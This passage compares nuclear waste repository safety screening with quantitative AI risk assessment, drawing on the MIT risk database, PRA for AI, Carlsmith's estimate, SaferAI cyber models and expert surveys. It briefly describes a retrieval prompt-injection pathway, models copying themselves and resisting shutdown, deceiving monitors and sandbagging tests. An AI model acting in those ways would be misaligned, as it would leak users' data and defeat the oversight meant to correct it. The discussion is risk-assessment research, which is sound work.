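A repository with several barriers can lose one without a large release. Ewing and Grambow describe repositories in clay that would meet their dose limits even if the waste dissolved as soon as the containers had corroded, because dissolved material moves slowly through clay. The evidence for this comes partly from measurements of how far substances have migrated through natural clay over millions of years, not only from models.

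Ewing and Grambow add that barriers provide redundancy only if they are independent and offer comparable protection over the same period. Glass might hold its waste for about 100,000 years, while clay could last for millions. The two are also not independent, since the glass dissolves more slowly if the clay keeps water away from it. Ewing and Grambow also object when engineers dismiss unfavorable findings about one barrier on the grounds that the others will compensate, because the safety case then lacks the redundancy it is supposed to have.

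They are also sceptical about safety margins. They think raising the calculated margin from a factor of 100 to 10,000 adds no confidence, but adding another working barrier does. The history of dose estimates for Yucca Mountain supports this view. A margin calculated with one set of models offers little protection if those models are wrong.

### Where the repositories stand in late 2026

Yucca Mountain stalled for political reasons before anyone could settle the technical case. Swift (2015), in *The Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository*, quotes the Department of Energy (DOE) as saying in 2010 that it was not calling the site unsafe or the application flawed, but considered the project "not a workable option". Congress stopped funding the project, and the licensing hearings have been suspended ever since, so Nevada's objections to the science have never received a full hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory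 Commission's staff finished their technical review in 2015 and found that the repository would meet the long-term safety requirements. They still advised against authorising construction because DOE had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

The United States still has no repository for spent fuel from power plants. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) counts 80 sites that store it and reports that the government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments. The Trump administration wants to store waste in states that volunteer, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Nevada's senators announced a bill in August 2026 to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently.

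Sweden broke ground on its repository at Forsmark in January 2025 (Joule Post, *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026*, 2026). Research continues alongside the project, and the government approved the next stage of the national research programme in June 2026.

Finland is the furthest ahead with a repository for spent fuel. On 22 October 2026, its government granted an operating licence for Onkalo, the repository at Olkiluoto. Onkalo will hold up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 copper canisters. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

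Onkalo has not yet taken any spent fuel. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator must first inspect the facility, and that the operator, Posiva, has not given a detailed schedule for starting. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027. Posiva must submit an updated case for the repository's long-term safety within ten years of receiving the licence. It expects to keep burying waste until the 2120s.

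## Could the same kind of list be made for AI?

Researchers have already compiled long lists of AI hazards. Screening such a list is much harder than compiling one, because the rules that repository analysts use to exclude entries mostly don't work for AI.

### The nearest thing to a catalogue

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) built it by searching for documents that classify these risks. They screened nearly 8,000 records with the help of machine learning software, added documents that experts recommended, and copied out every category of risk. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). By March 2026, the database had 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

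Pooling documents improves coverage. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that in the first version, even the most thorough document missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them.

The database resembles the Yucca Mountain list at its longest, when the team had merged several catalogues into 1,737 entries but had not yet sorted them. Jackson and colleagues point out that many of the database's 1,725 risks overlap, although Slattery and colleagues call them "distinct". The source documents also use words inconsistently. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. Slattery and colleagues rejected 87 entries, including one that read "Governance - Regulation", because they did not describe a risk.

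They left the duplicates separate but sorted the entries in two ways. The first is by cause: whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The second is by subject, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines each one.

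The subdomains in the MIT database mix causes with effects. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a feature of a system, "Cyberattacks, weapons development or use and mass harm" combines events with their results, and "Loss of human agency and autonomy" could be either a process or a harm. Analysts would have to separate these before they could build scenarios. They would also have to choose a particular AI system to assess, because the database covers all AI. The Yucca Mountain team could exclude everything about salt because they knew which rock the repository would be in.

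### Starting from the system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start with a particular system and ask how it could lead to harm. Their method, "PRA for AI", has four groups of things to examine, which they call aspects.

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about high-risk subjects, such as biology or computer security.
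- Affordances are what its setting allows, such as the tools it can reach and who can gain access to it.
- Impact domains are where the harm would occur: to individuals, society or the natural world.

These groups contain about 60 narrower aspects, each with examples of hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that the examples are complete, and they expect assessors to add their own.

Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level that is plausible for the system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack, and from incompetence, such as bad advice to the operators of a power plant. They can also consider combinations of aspects. For example, a system with advanced reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might plan an attack that would be impossible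 without all three. But 60 aspects form about 1,800 pairs, compared with 168 boxes in the Yucca Mountain team's grid, so assessors could examine only some of the pairs closely.

Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forwards, they start with an aspect of the system and ask what could follow. For example, some AI systems look up documents before they answer, so an attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions. The system might later retrieve it during a routine task and obey by sending private data to the attacker. Working backwards, assessors start with a harm, such as mass manipulation of the public, and ask what a system would need to cause it. To manipulate the public, a system would need a detailed understanding of human psychology, which might come from strong reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour.

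To estimate how likely a pathway is, assessors break it into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 1% and 0.1% gives five in a million. Test results can inform the estimates for individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors can use that as partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

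Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a broad likelihood band rather than give an exact probability. Most of these bands cover a factor of ten, and the likelihoods apply to the whole assessment period. Assessors also choose one of six severity bands, and a table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of that table is shown below.

| Deaths | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
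|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 or more | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 40,000 or more | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 500 million or more | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The only lower band covers odds of one in a trillion or less, and everything in it has a risk level of 0. No band covers odds between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. This gap matters for the worst outcomes, since a global catastrophe has a risk level of 6 in the band above the gap and 0 in the band below it.

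The results go into a report card, which shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and keep the highest. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because averaging could hide a serious risk. But the maximum doesn't show how many serious risks there are. Ten independent scenarios at level 6 produce the same overall score as one, although the chance that at least one of them happens is up to ten times higher. DOE, by contrast, added up the doses from its scenario classes.

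PRA for AI is also less developed than the repository methods. The 2025 paper describes a spreadsheet that was in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and they acknowledge that assessors find it hard to tell one very low probability from another. Their method has no formal rule for excluding hazards. Assessors use their judgement to pick the pathways that seem most severe, and record why they think they have covered enough.

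### Trying to screen six entries

The following example, which is not from any published assessment, applies two of the Yucca Mountain screening rules to AI. Suppose analysts are assessing one leading AI model over the next ten years and define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. They exclude an entry if its frequency is below one in 100 million per year, or if omitting it would not significantly change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

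| Entry | Kind | Can they exclude it on probability? | Can they exclude it on consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) | Feature | No, some people already have access | Unclear, it depends on who they are and what the model can do |
| The model's knowledge of dangerous biology | Feature | No, if tests show that it has such knowledge | Unclear, attackers may lack something else |
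| Theft of the weights | Event | No, nobody can show that it is rare enough | Unclear, it depends on the thief |
| The model copies itself to outside computers and resists shutdown | Event | No, for the same reason | Unclear, it depends on what the model does next |
| Growing institutional dependence on AI | Process | No, assuming it is already under way | Unclear, it may make other disasters worse |
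| Students' use of AI to plagiarise | Process | No, it is common | Yes, it has no plausible route to 10,000 deaths |

Only plagiarism can be excluded with any confidence. Many entries in the MIT database concern harms that are real but far from catastrophic, so the exercise achieves something, but it fails for the entries that matter most.

### No agreed probability limit

An uneventful record cannot show that an event is as rare as the limit requires. If an event with a constant frequency has not happened in *n* years, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 3/*n* per year. If 100 similar models had each been in use for four years and none had copied itself and resisted shutdown, they could conclude from those 400 model-years, with the same confidence, that the frequency is below about 0.75% per year. Showing that it is below one in 100 million per year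 would take about 300 million model-years without such an event.

Geologists had the same problem at Yucca Mountain, where even 11 million years without an intrusion was not enough to show that the frequency was below the limit. But they had a physical theory of how magma moves and a map of past eruptions. AI analysts have no comparable way to estimate how often a model would resist shutdown.

The right limit for AI is also unclear. The American limit of one in 100 million per year amounts to about one in 10,000 over 10,000 years. If analysts used the same annual limit for a ten-year AI assessment, they could ignore events with a total chance of up to one in 10 million. If they instead used the total of one in 10,000, the annual limit would be one in 100,000. The two limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and the nuclear rule gives no reason to prefer either.

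Neither limit takes severity into account. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a repository. Volcanic intrusion was just frequent enough for DOE to include it, and the calculated dose was far below the legal limit, so excluding a slightly rarer event of the same kind would have made little difference. But a one-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths.

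Analysts could use a probability cutoff that falls as the harm increases. For example, they could exclude everything with a risk level of 3 or lower in the table by Wisakanto and colleagues, who do not propose this themselves. They would then exclude events that kill between 700 and 40,000 people if the probability was below one in 10,000. Above 40,000 deaths, the cutoff would be one in a million. They would keep any event that could kill 500 million people, even if its probability was one in 100 million.

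A sliding limit makes more sense for AI, but someone still has to decide how strict it should be. Touzet and colleagues argue that how much risk a society should tolerate is a subjective question that calls for democratic deliberation, and they leave it to policymakers. Until policymakers decide, two competent teams could screen the same list and reach different results.

### Screening by consequence needs a model of the consequences

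Repository analysts can often exclude an entry by showing that it does not affect an intermediate quantity, such as the amount of radioactive material in the water leaving the repository. AI analysts have few such quantities. Developers measure what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not measures of risk. A high score on biology questions matters a lot if would-be attackers lack knowledge, and much less if they lack laboratory skills or materials. To decide whether to exclude biological knowledge, analysts would need a model of the whole attack, but Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios usually do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

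Institutional dependence is even harder to screen. If hospitals and power companies replace experienced staff with AI until they can no longer work without it, nobody may die for years, but a later outage or cyberattack could do far more damage. To exclude dependence, analysts would have to show that it would not significantly worsen any disaster. They would need to model those disasters first, although the purpose of screening is to decide what to model.

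Wisakanto and colleagues have terms for such effects. For example, they use "entrainment" to mean that the use of an AI system creates pressure on others to keep using it too. The term may prompt assessors to consider a process they would have missed, but they can't learn from it how many people the process might harm.

Analysts can sometimes exclude a pathway by showing that the AI system cannot perform a step it requires. For example, a model that cannot write working computer code will not design new malicious software by itself. This is the closest AI equivalent to a geologist's argument that even the fastest erosion would not expose the waste. This reasoning works best for weak models and requires good evidence of inability. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a failed test does not prove that a model lacks a capability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it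 out.

### Failures that nobody can list

A more basic objection, which Jackson and colleagues raise against reactor methods, is that analysts would struggle to list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. People find new uses for it, and the harm depends on the attackers, their targets and the defences as well as on the system.

Jackson and colleagues argue that if analysts study only some of the possible scenarios, their total may be a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release, as a safety case must. There is also no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological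 weapons or loss of control.

Repository lists can't be proved complete either, and regulators still find them useful, but lists of AI risks are probably less complete. When DOE checked its list against new entries in the international catalogue, it found nothing missing. In the MIT database, Slattery and colleagues found risks from interactions between several AI systems in only 7% of the documents, or about five of the 74, and the welfare of AI systems in only 3%. When a search turns up several subjects only a few times, it has probably missed others.

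A better reply is that a written list lets other people challenge omissions. Outsiders suggested 122 documents for the MIT database between May 2024 and December 2025, and Slattery and colleagues accepted 31. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions for every pathway, so a critic can dispute a particular step. Such scrutiny makes careless or self-serving omissions harder to hide, but it doesn't help with failures the critics haven't thought of either. A list can even make those failures harder to spot. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page from the PRA for AI project, acknowledges that ready-made categories might discourage assessors from considering unusual scenarios.

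The top-down approach offers the most useful reply. Repository analysts using it suppose that a barrier has failed without saying how, and AI analysts could do the same with safeguards. They might consider four: the weights are secure, the model refuses dangerous requests, a monitoring system detects harmful actions, and operators can shut the model down. Each either works or fails, which gives 16 combinations, few enough to study them all. For example, analysts could ask what would happen if monitoring and shutdown both failed, without needing to know whether the cause was a software fault, a careless employee or deception by the model.

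This approach covers unknown causes of failure, but only for identified safeguards. It would probably miss growing dependence on AI, because dependence can grow without any particular safeguard failing. Analysts would still have to work out what people or the AI system would do once the safeguards had failed.

The top-down approach does not provide a probability either. Analysts cannot get one by multiplying the failure rates of the four safeguards, because one cause could defeat several of them. A model that can deceive its monitors might also be good at avoiding shutdown. Unless analysts can estimate how often safeguards fail together, they cannot include the 16 combinations in a total risk figure. They can still use the combinations to test a design, as repository analysts do with "what if" scenarios.

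## What models already calculate a probability of AI catastrophe?

The published models of AI risk avoid much of the screening problem by starting with a few chosen scenarios. The best-known model multiplies probabilities estimated by a philosopher to get the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. More recent models use test results and panels of experts, but they estimate the annual cost of particular cyber attacks rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

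### A chain of premises

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for catastrophes from artificial superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people). The tree includes conditions such as an AI system that could repeatedly improve itself and the failure of measures to keep it safe. Barrett and Baum offered it as a basis for later calculations, not as an estimate of the risk.

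Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that each premise in a chain of this kind will be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are. It considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how they could gain power over the world, and outperform the best people at important tasks such as science and persuasion.

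| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
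| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Modest changes to the individual probabilities are enough to produce a revision that large. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 2%.

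A single number for each premise also doesn't show how unsure its author is. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which published its main report in 2022, used the modelling software Analytica to map the disagreements behind such arguments as a network of linked questions. In 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica so users could give each premise a distribution instead of one value.

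Using distributions for the premises does not necessarily change the overall probability. If the uncertainties about the premises are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so Carlsmith's 5% would not change. But distributions let users see how widely the answer could vary and which premise matters most.

### Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too small?

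In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this as an example of what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that people who split an event into many stages tend to underestimate its probability because they forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

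Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith defined his probabilities this way, and he gave one premise 95%. A long chain can also make a risk look too large if its author leaves out a step that could fail. The objection about other routes is harder to answer, because Carlsmith's six premises describe only one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

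An invented example shows how much dependence between steps can matter. Suppose that a harmful outcome requires five steps, and that each has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Now suppose that the steps have a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. In half of cases the attacker is skilled and each step has a 90% chance of succeeding. In the other half, the attacker is unskilled and each step has a 10% chance. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the chance that all five succeed is

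½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The probability is almost ten times higher, although the estimate for each step is still 50%. If the first step succeeds, the attacker is probably skilled, so the second has an 82% chance of success. If the earlier steps succeed, the chance is 89% for the third step and about 90% for each of the last two. An expert could therefore be right to give each step 50% and still get the total badly wrong by multiplying the five estimates together.

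Dependence has the opposite effect when any one of the steps would be enough to cause harm.

| | All five steps succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 3% | 97% |
| Steps with a common cause | 30% | 70% |

The common cause could also be an unknown fact about the world, such as whether advanced AI is easy to control. In that case, the true probability that all five steps succeed would be either 59% or almost zero, and 30% would only be the average. Repository analysts use their two-loop method to prevent averaging from hiding this kind of uncertainty.

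Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect dependence. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. They point out that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. But modelling every relationship soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

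### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method that relies less on one person's judgement. They work at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. For attacks by people who use AI, they calculate

expected annual harm = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success.

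To choose scenarios, analysts classify attacks by attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues suggest categories for cybersecurity that give 560 combinations. Analysts drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. They favour attacks that have been common and that AI is likely to make easier or more frequent.

**Building the scenarios.** Analysts then break P into the steps an attacker must complete. Experts can answer narrow questions more easily, and analysts can match a narrow step to a test of AI. But a detailed chain of steps leaves out routes that an expert might have considered in a broader judgement. Experts may also imagine a different attack for each step, so the combined numbers do not describe any attack that could happen.

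The next step is to set a baseline by estimating the risk without AI from past frequencies and accounts of real attacks. An expert in the field reviews the numbers. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three false numbers.

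**Choosing key risk indicators.** A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that analysts use to set or update an input of a risk model. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems, as indicators. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would provide more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the attack step, including some that the best AI systems cannot yet solve. Analysts rank the tasks by difficulty.

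Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. To estimate it, analysts pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete the step with an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, so they give a range as well as a best estimate.

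Connecting the experts' answers gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to probability. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can test it on the benchmark and read the probability off the curve without asking the experts again.

**Propagating the uncertainty.** Analysts fit a distribution to each expert's range. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as damage they use a related one, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

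μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions and calculates the annual harm. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution for the harm.

The following invented figures show a single draw.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
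|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected annual harm | $50 million | $144 million | 2.88 |

No input rises by more than 60%, but the expected harm almost triples. Because the inputs multiply, analysts can compare logarithms to work out how much each one contributes to the increase. Higher odds of success account for about 44% of it (ln(1.6) / ln(2.88)).

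The method picks one expert at a time, which preserves the tendency of a pessimist to be pessimistic about everything. But Murray and colleagues do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although they expect an easier attack to attract more people. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 attackers, each with a 1% chance of success, or 300 attackers, each with a 3% chance. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives four successful attacks, but the correct average is five.

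### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers from level 1, for amateurs, to level 5, for the most capable states. It breaks the attacks into steps using the 14 types of action in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it.

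They used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They considered both AI at the level of October 2025, when the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and a future AI that could solve every task they used.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
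|---|---|---|
| Phishing (fraudulent messages) | 1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing login details for sale | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
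| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The estimates for the future AI were significantly higher again. None of the four inputs in the formula accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

Most of the results in the table come from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues used to play five experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. The team also approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and even that required each of them to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

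For ransomware against small firms, the team could compare the simulated experts' estimates with those of human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates led to much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts may have underestimated the total risk.

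They report the mean and the middle half of each distribution. With the human experts' figures, the mean increase in risk was above the middle half, so more than three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. A minority of very high values pulled the mean up, as in the Yucca Mountain assessment. The uncertainty grew in nearly every scenario as the assumed AI became more capable.

The two decreases in the table are probably misleading. One reason the simulated experts gave for them was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the experts also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the mean even if AI makes an attack worse.

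Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most likely damage from an attack without AI is $1 million, and the range is zero to $20 million. The mean of the PERT distribution is $4 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.5 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $3 million, the mean falls to about $1.6 million. Expected damage falls by 60% even though the estimate for a typical attack has risen, because the new range leaves out the rare, most damaging attacks.

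Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The increases for seven scenarios are reasonable evidence about the direction of change, but not about its size. In the models, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and defenders do not improve their defences in response.

Some of the predictions are testable. One model predicts a large rise in the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see such a rise, and its absence would count against the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and criminals' methods are both constantly changing.

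### Bayesian networks and risk limits

SaferAI's models are a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities directly influence others. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) proposes a broader use of such networks, which would cover defences as well as attackers and AI capabilities. The aim is to estimate the probability that AI has pushed cyber threats past a limit at which developers or governments should act.

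In their phishing example, one node represents the increase in phishing due to AI and has four states. The probabilities of those states might depend on how easily criminals can obtain suitable AI tools and how well email filters work. Some of the numbers can come from experiments. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on a link in phishing messages from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts, and 12% for traditional phishing.

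Analysts can combine such data with expert opinion by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks that a type of attack succeeds 20% of the time, and analysts give this view the weight of ten observations, or two successes in ten attempts. If tests then produce 15 successes in 30 attempts, the updated probability is

(2 + 15) / (10 + 30) = 42.5%

If analysts gave the experts' judgment a weight of 100 observations, the same tests would raise the estimate only to 27%. The network therefore responds more slowly to evidence when analysts start with more confidence in the experts.

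Analysts can also assume that the risk has passed the limit and calculate which causes would then be more likely. This helps them decide what to monitor. A fixed cutoff on a benchmark score can't provide this information.

One of the paper's arguments for Bayesian networks is that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires historical data to define the distributions. This argument is weak because experts can supply the distributions instead, as they did for the frequency of volcanic intrusions that DOE sampled. The two techniques are also compatible, since SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the results of its Bayesian networks.

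A more serious problem is that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. A rise in successful phishing might lead companies to install better filters, which might lead criminals to change their messages, which would then affect the amount of successful phishing. Arrows drawn for these effects would lead back to the first node. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes standard networks less suitable for systems whose parts keep responding to one another.

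Analysts can get around the restriction by giving each quantity a separate node for each period, so that phishing in January affects filters in February, which affect phishing in March. But this requires many more probabilities. If a node has four states and depends on five others with four states each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of causes. Each combination needs three probabilities, since the fourth follows from the others, so the node needs 3,072. Analysts can reduce the number with simplifying assumptions, but they would have little data to check them.

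### Beyond cyber attacks and the next year

The SaferAI models cover a small part of the risk from AI. The team chose to model nine scenarios in detail rather than cover more, and it does not combine them into a total. A total would omit most kinds of attack and could count some harm twice, since criminals may use login details stolen in one scenario to carry out the ransomware attacks in another. In the models, an attack can succeed only by the routes they include, and there is no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

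The results also don't give the probability of a catastrophe. The experts estimate average damage, and the simulation shows how unsure they are about that average, not how much damage could vary from year to year. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, of which $10 million comes from the one exceptional attack. An expert thinking about typical attacks could easily overlook it. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

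The method also covers only the near future. The team chose scenarios for the following 12 months, so they gave less weight to new kinds of attack. The curves can cover later AI systems, but only until those systems solve every task in the benchmark. Carlsmith looked almost 50 years ahead, but he had no measurements he could use to decide when to change his probabilities.

Murray and colleagues believe that their method could also work for loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the same sense, since an AI system cannot escape control in a world without AI. Analysts would therefore have to estimate the whole risk rather than multiply a known baseline risk.

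They would also need different indicators, because a benchmark measures what an AI system can do, while loss of control also depends on how often the system acts against its instructions. The system might also perform badly on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that undetected abilities could lead analysts to underestimate many risks at once. If there were a 20% chance that the tests had missed something that made the true risk ten times the estimate, the expected risk would be 2.8 times the estimate.

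This sketch, which is not from any published model, shows where the evidence would run out. Suppose that companies use a million AI agents with enough access to do serious damage, and that each attempts a dangerous unauthorised action once in 1,000 years on average. That makes 1,000 attempts a year. If safeguards stop 99% of them, ten a year get through. Companies could estimate these three inputs by counting their agents, looking for past attempts in their records and testing the safeguards.

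The last input is the probability that an action that gets through causes a catastrophe people cannot stop. If it is one in 1,000, the expected frequency is one catastrophe per century. If it is one in a billion, the expected frequency is one in 100 million per year, the threshold below which DOE could leave an event out of the Yucca Mountain assessment. Better data on the other three inputs would not show which probability is closer to the truth.

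## How far can expert probabilities about AI be trusted?

The last input in that sketch would have to come from expert judgement. Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely an AI catastrophe is, and typical answers range from one in 10,000 to one in two. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions. But people still disagree widely when they answer the same question, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell whose answer is better.

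### Who answered, and what they said

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, they asked 1,321 of the researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

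Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT database in three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only subjects they were familiar with, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, each rater divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

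The Delphi experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. If companies and governments took no further measures, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If companies and governments took cost-effective measures, the average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

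The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the American non-profit ran from June to October 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

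| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm, as defined above | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 2% |
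| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2030 | 0.35% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2030 | 0.01% |
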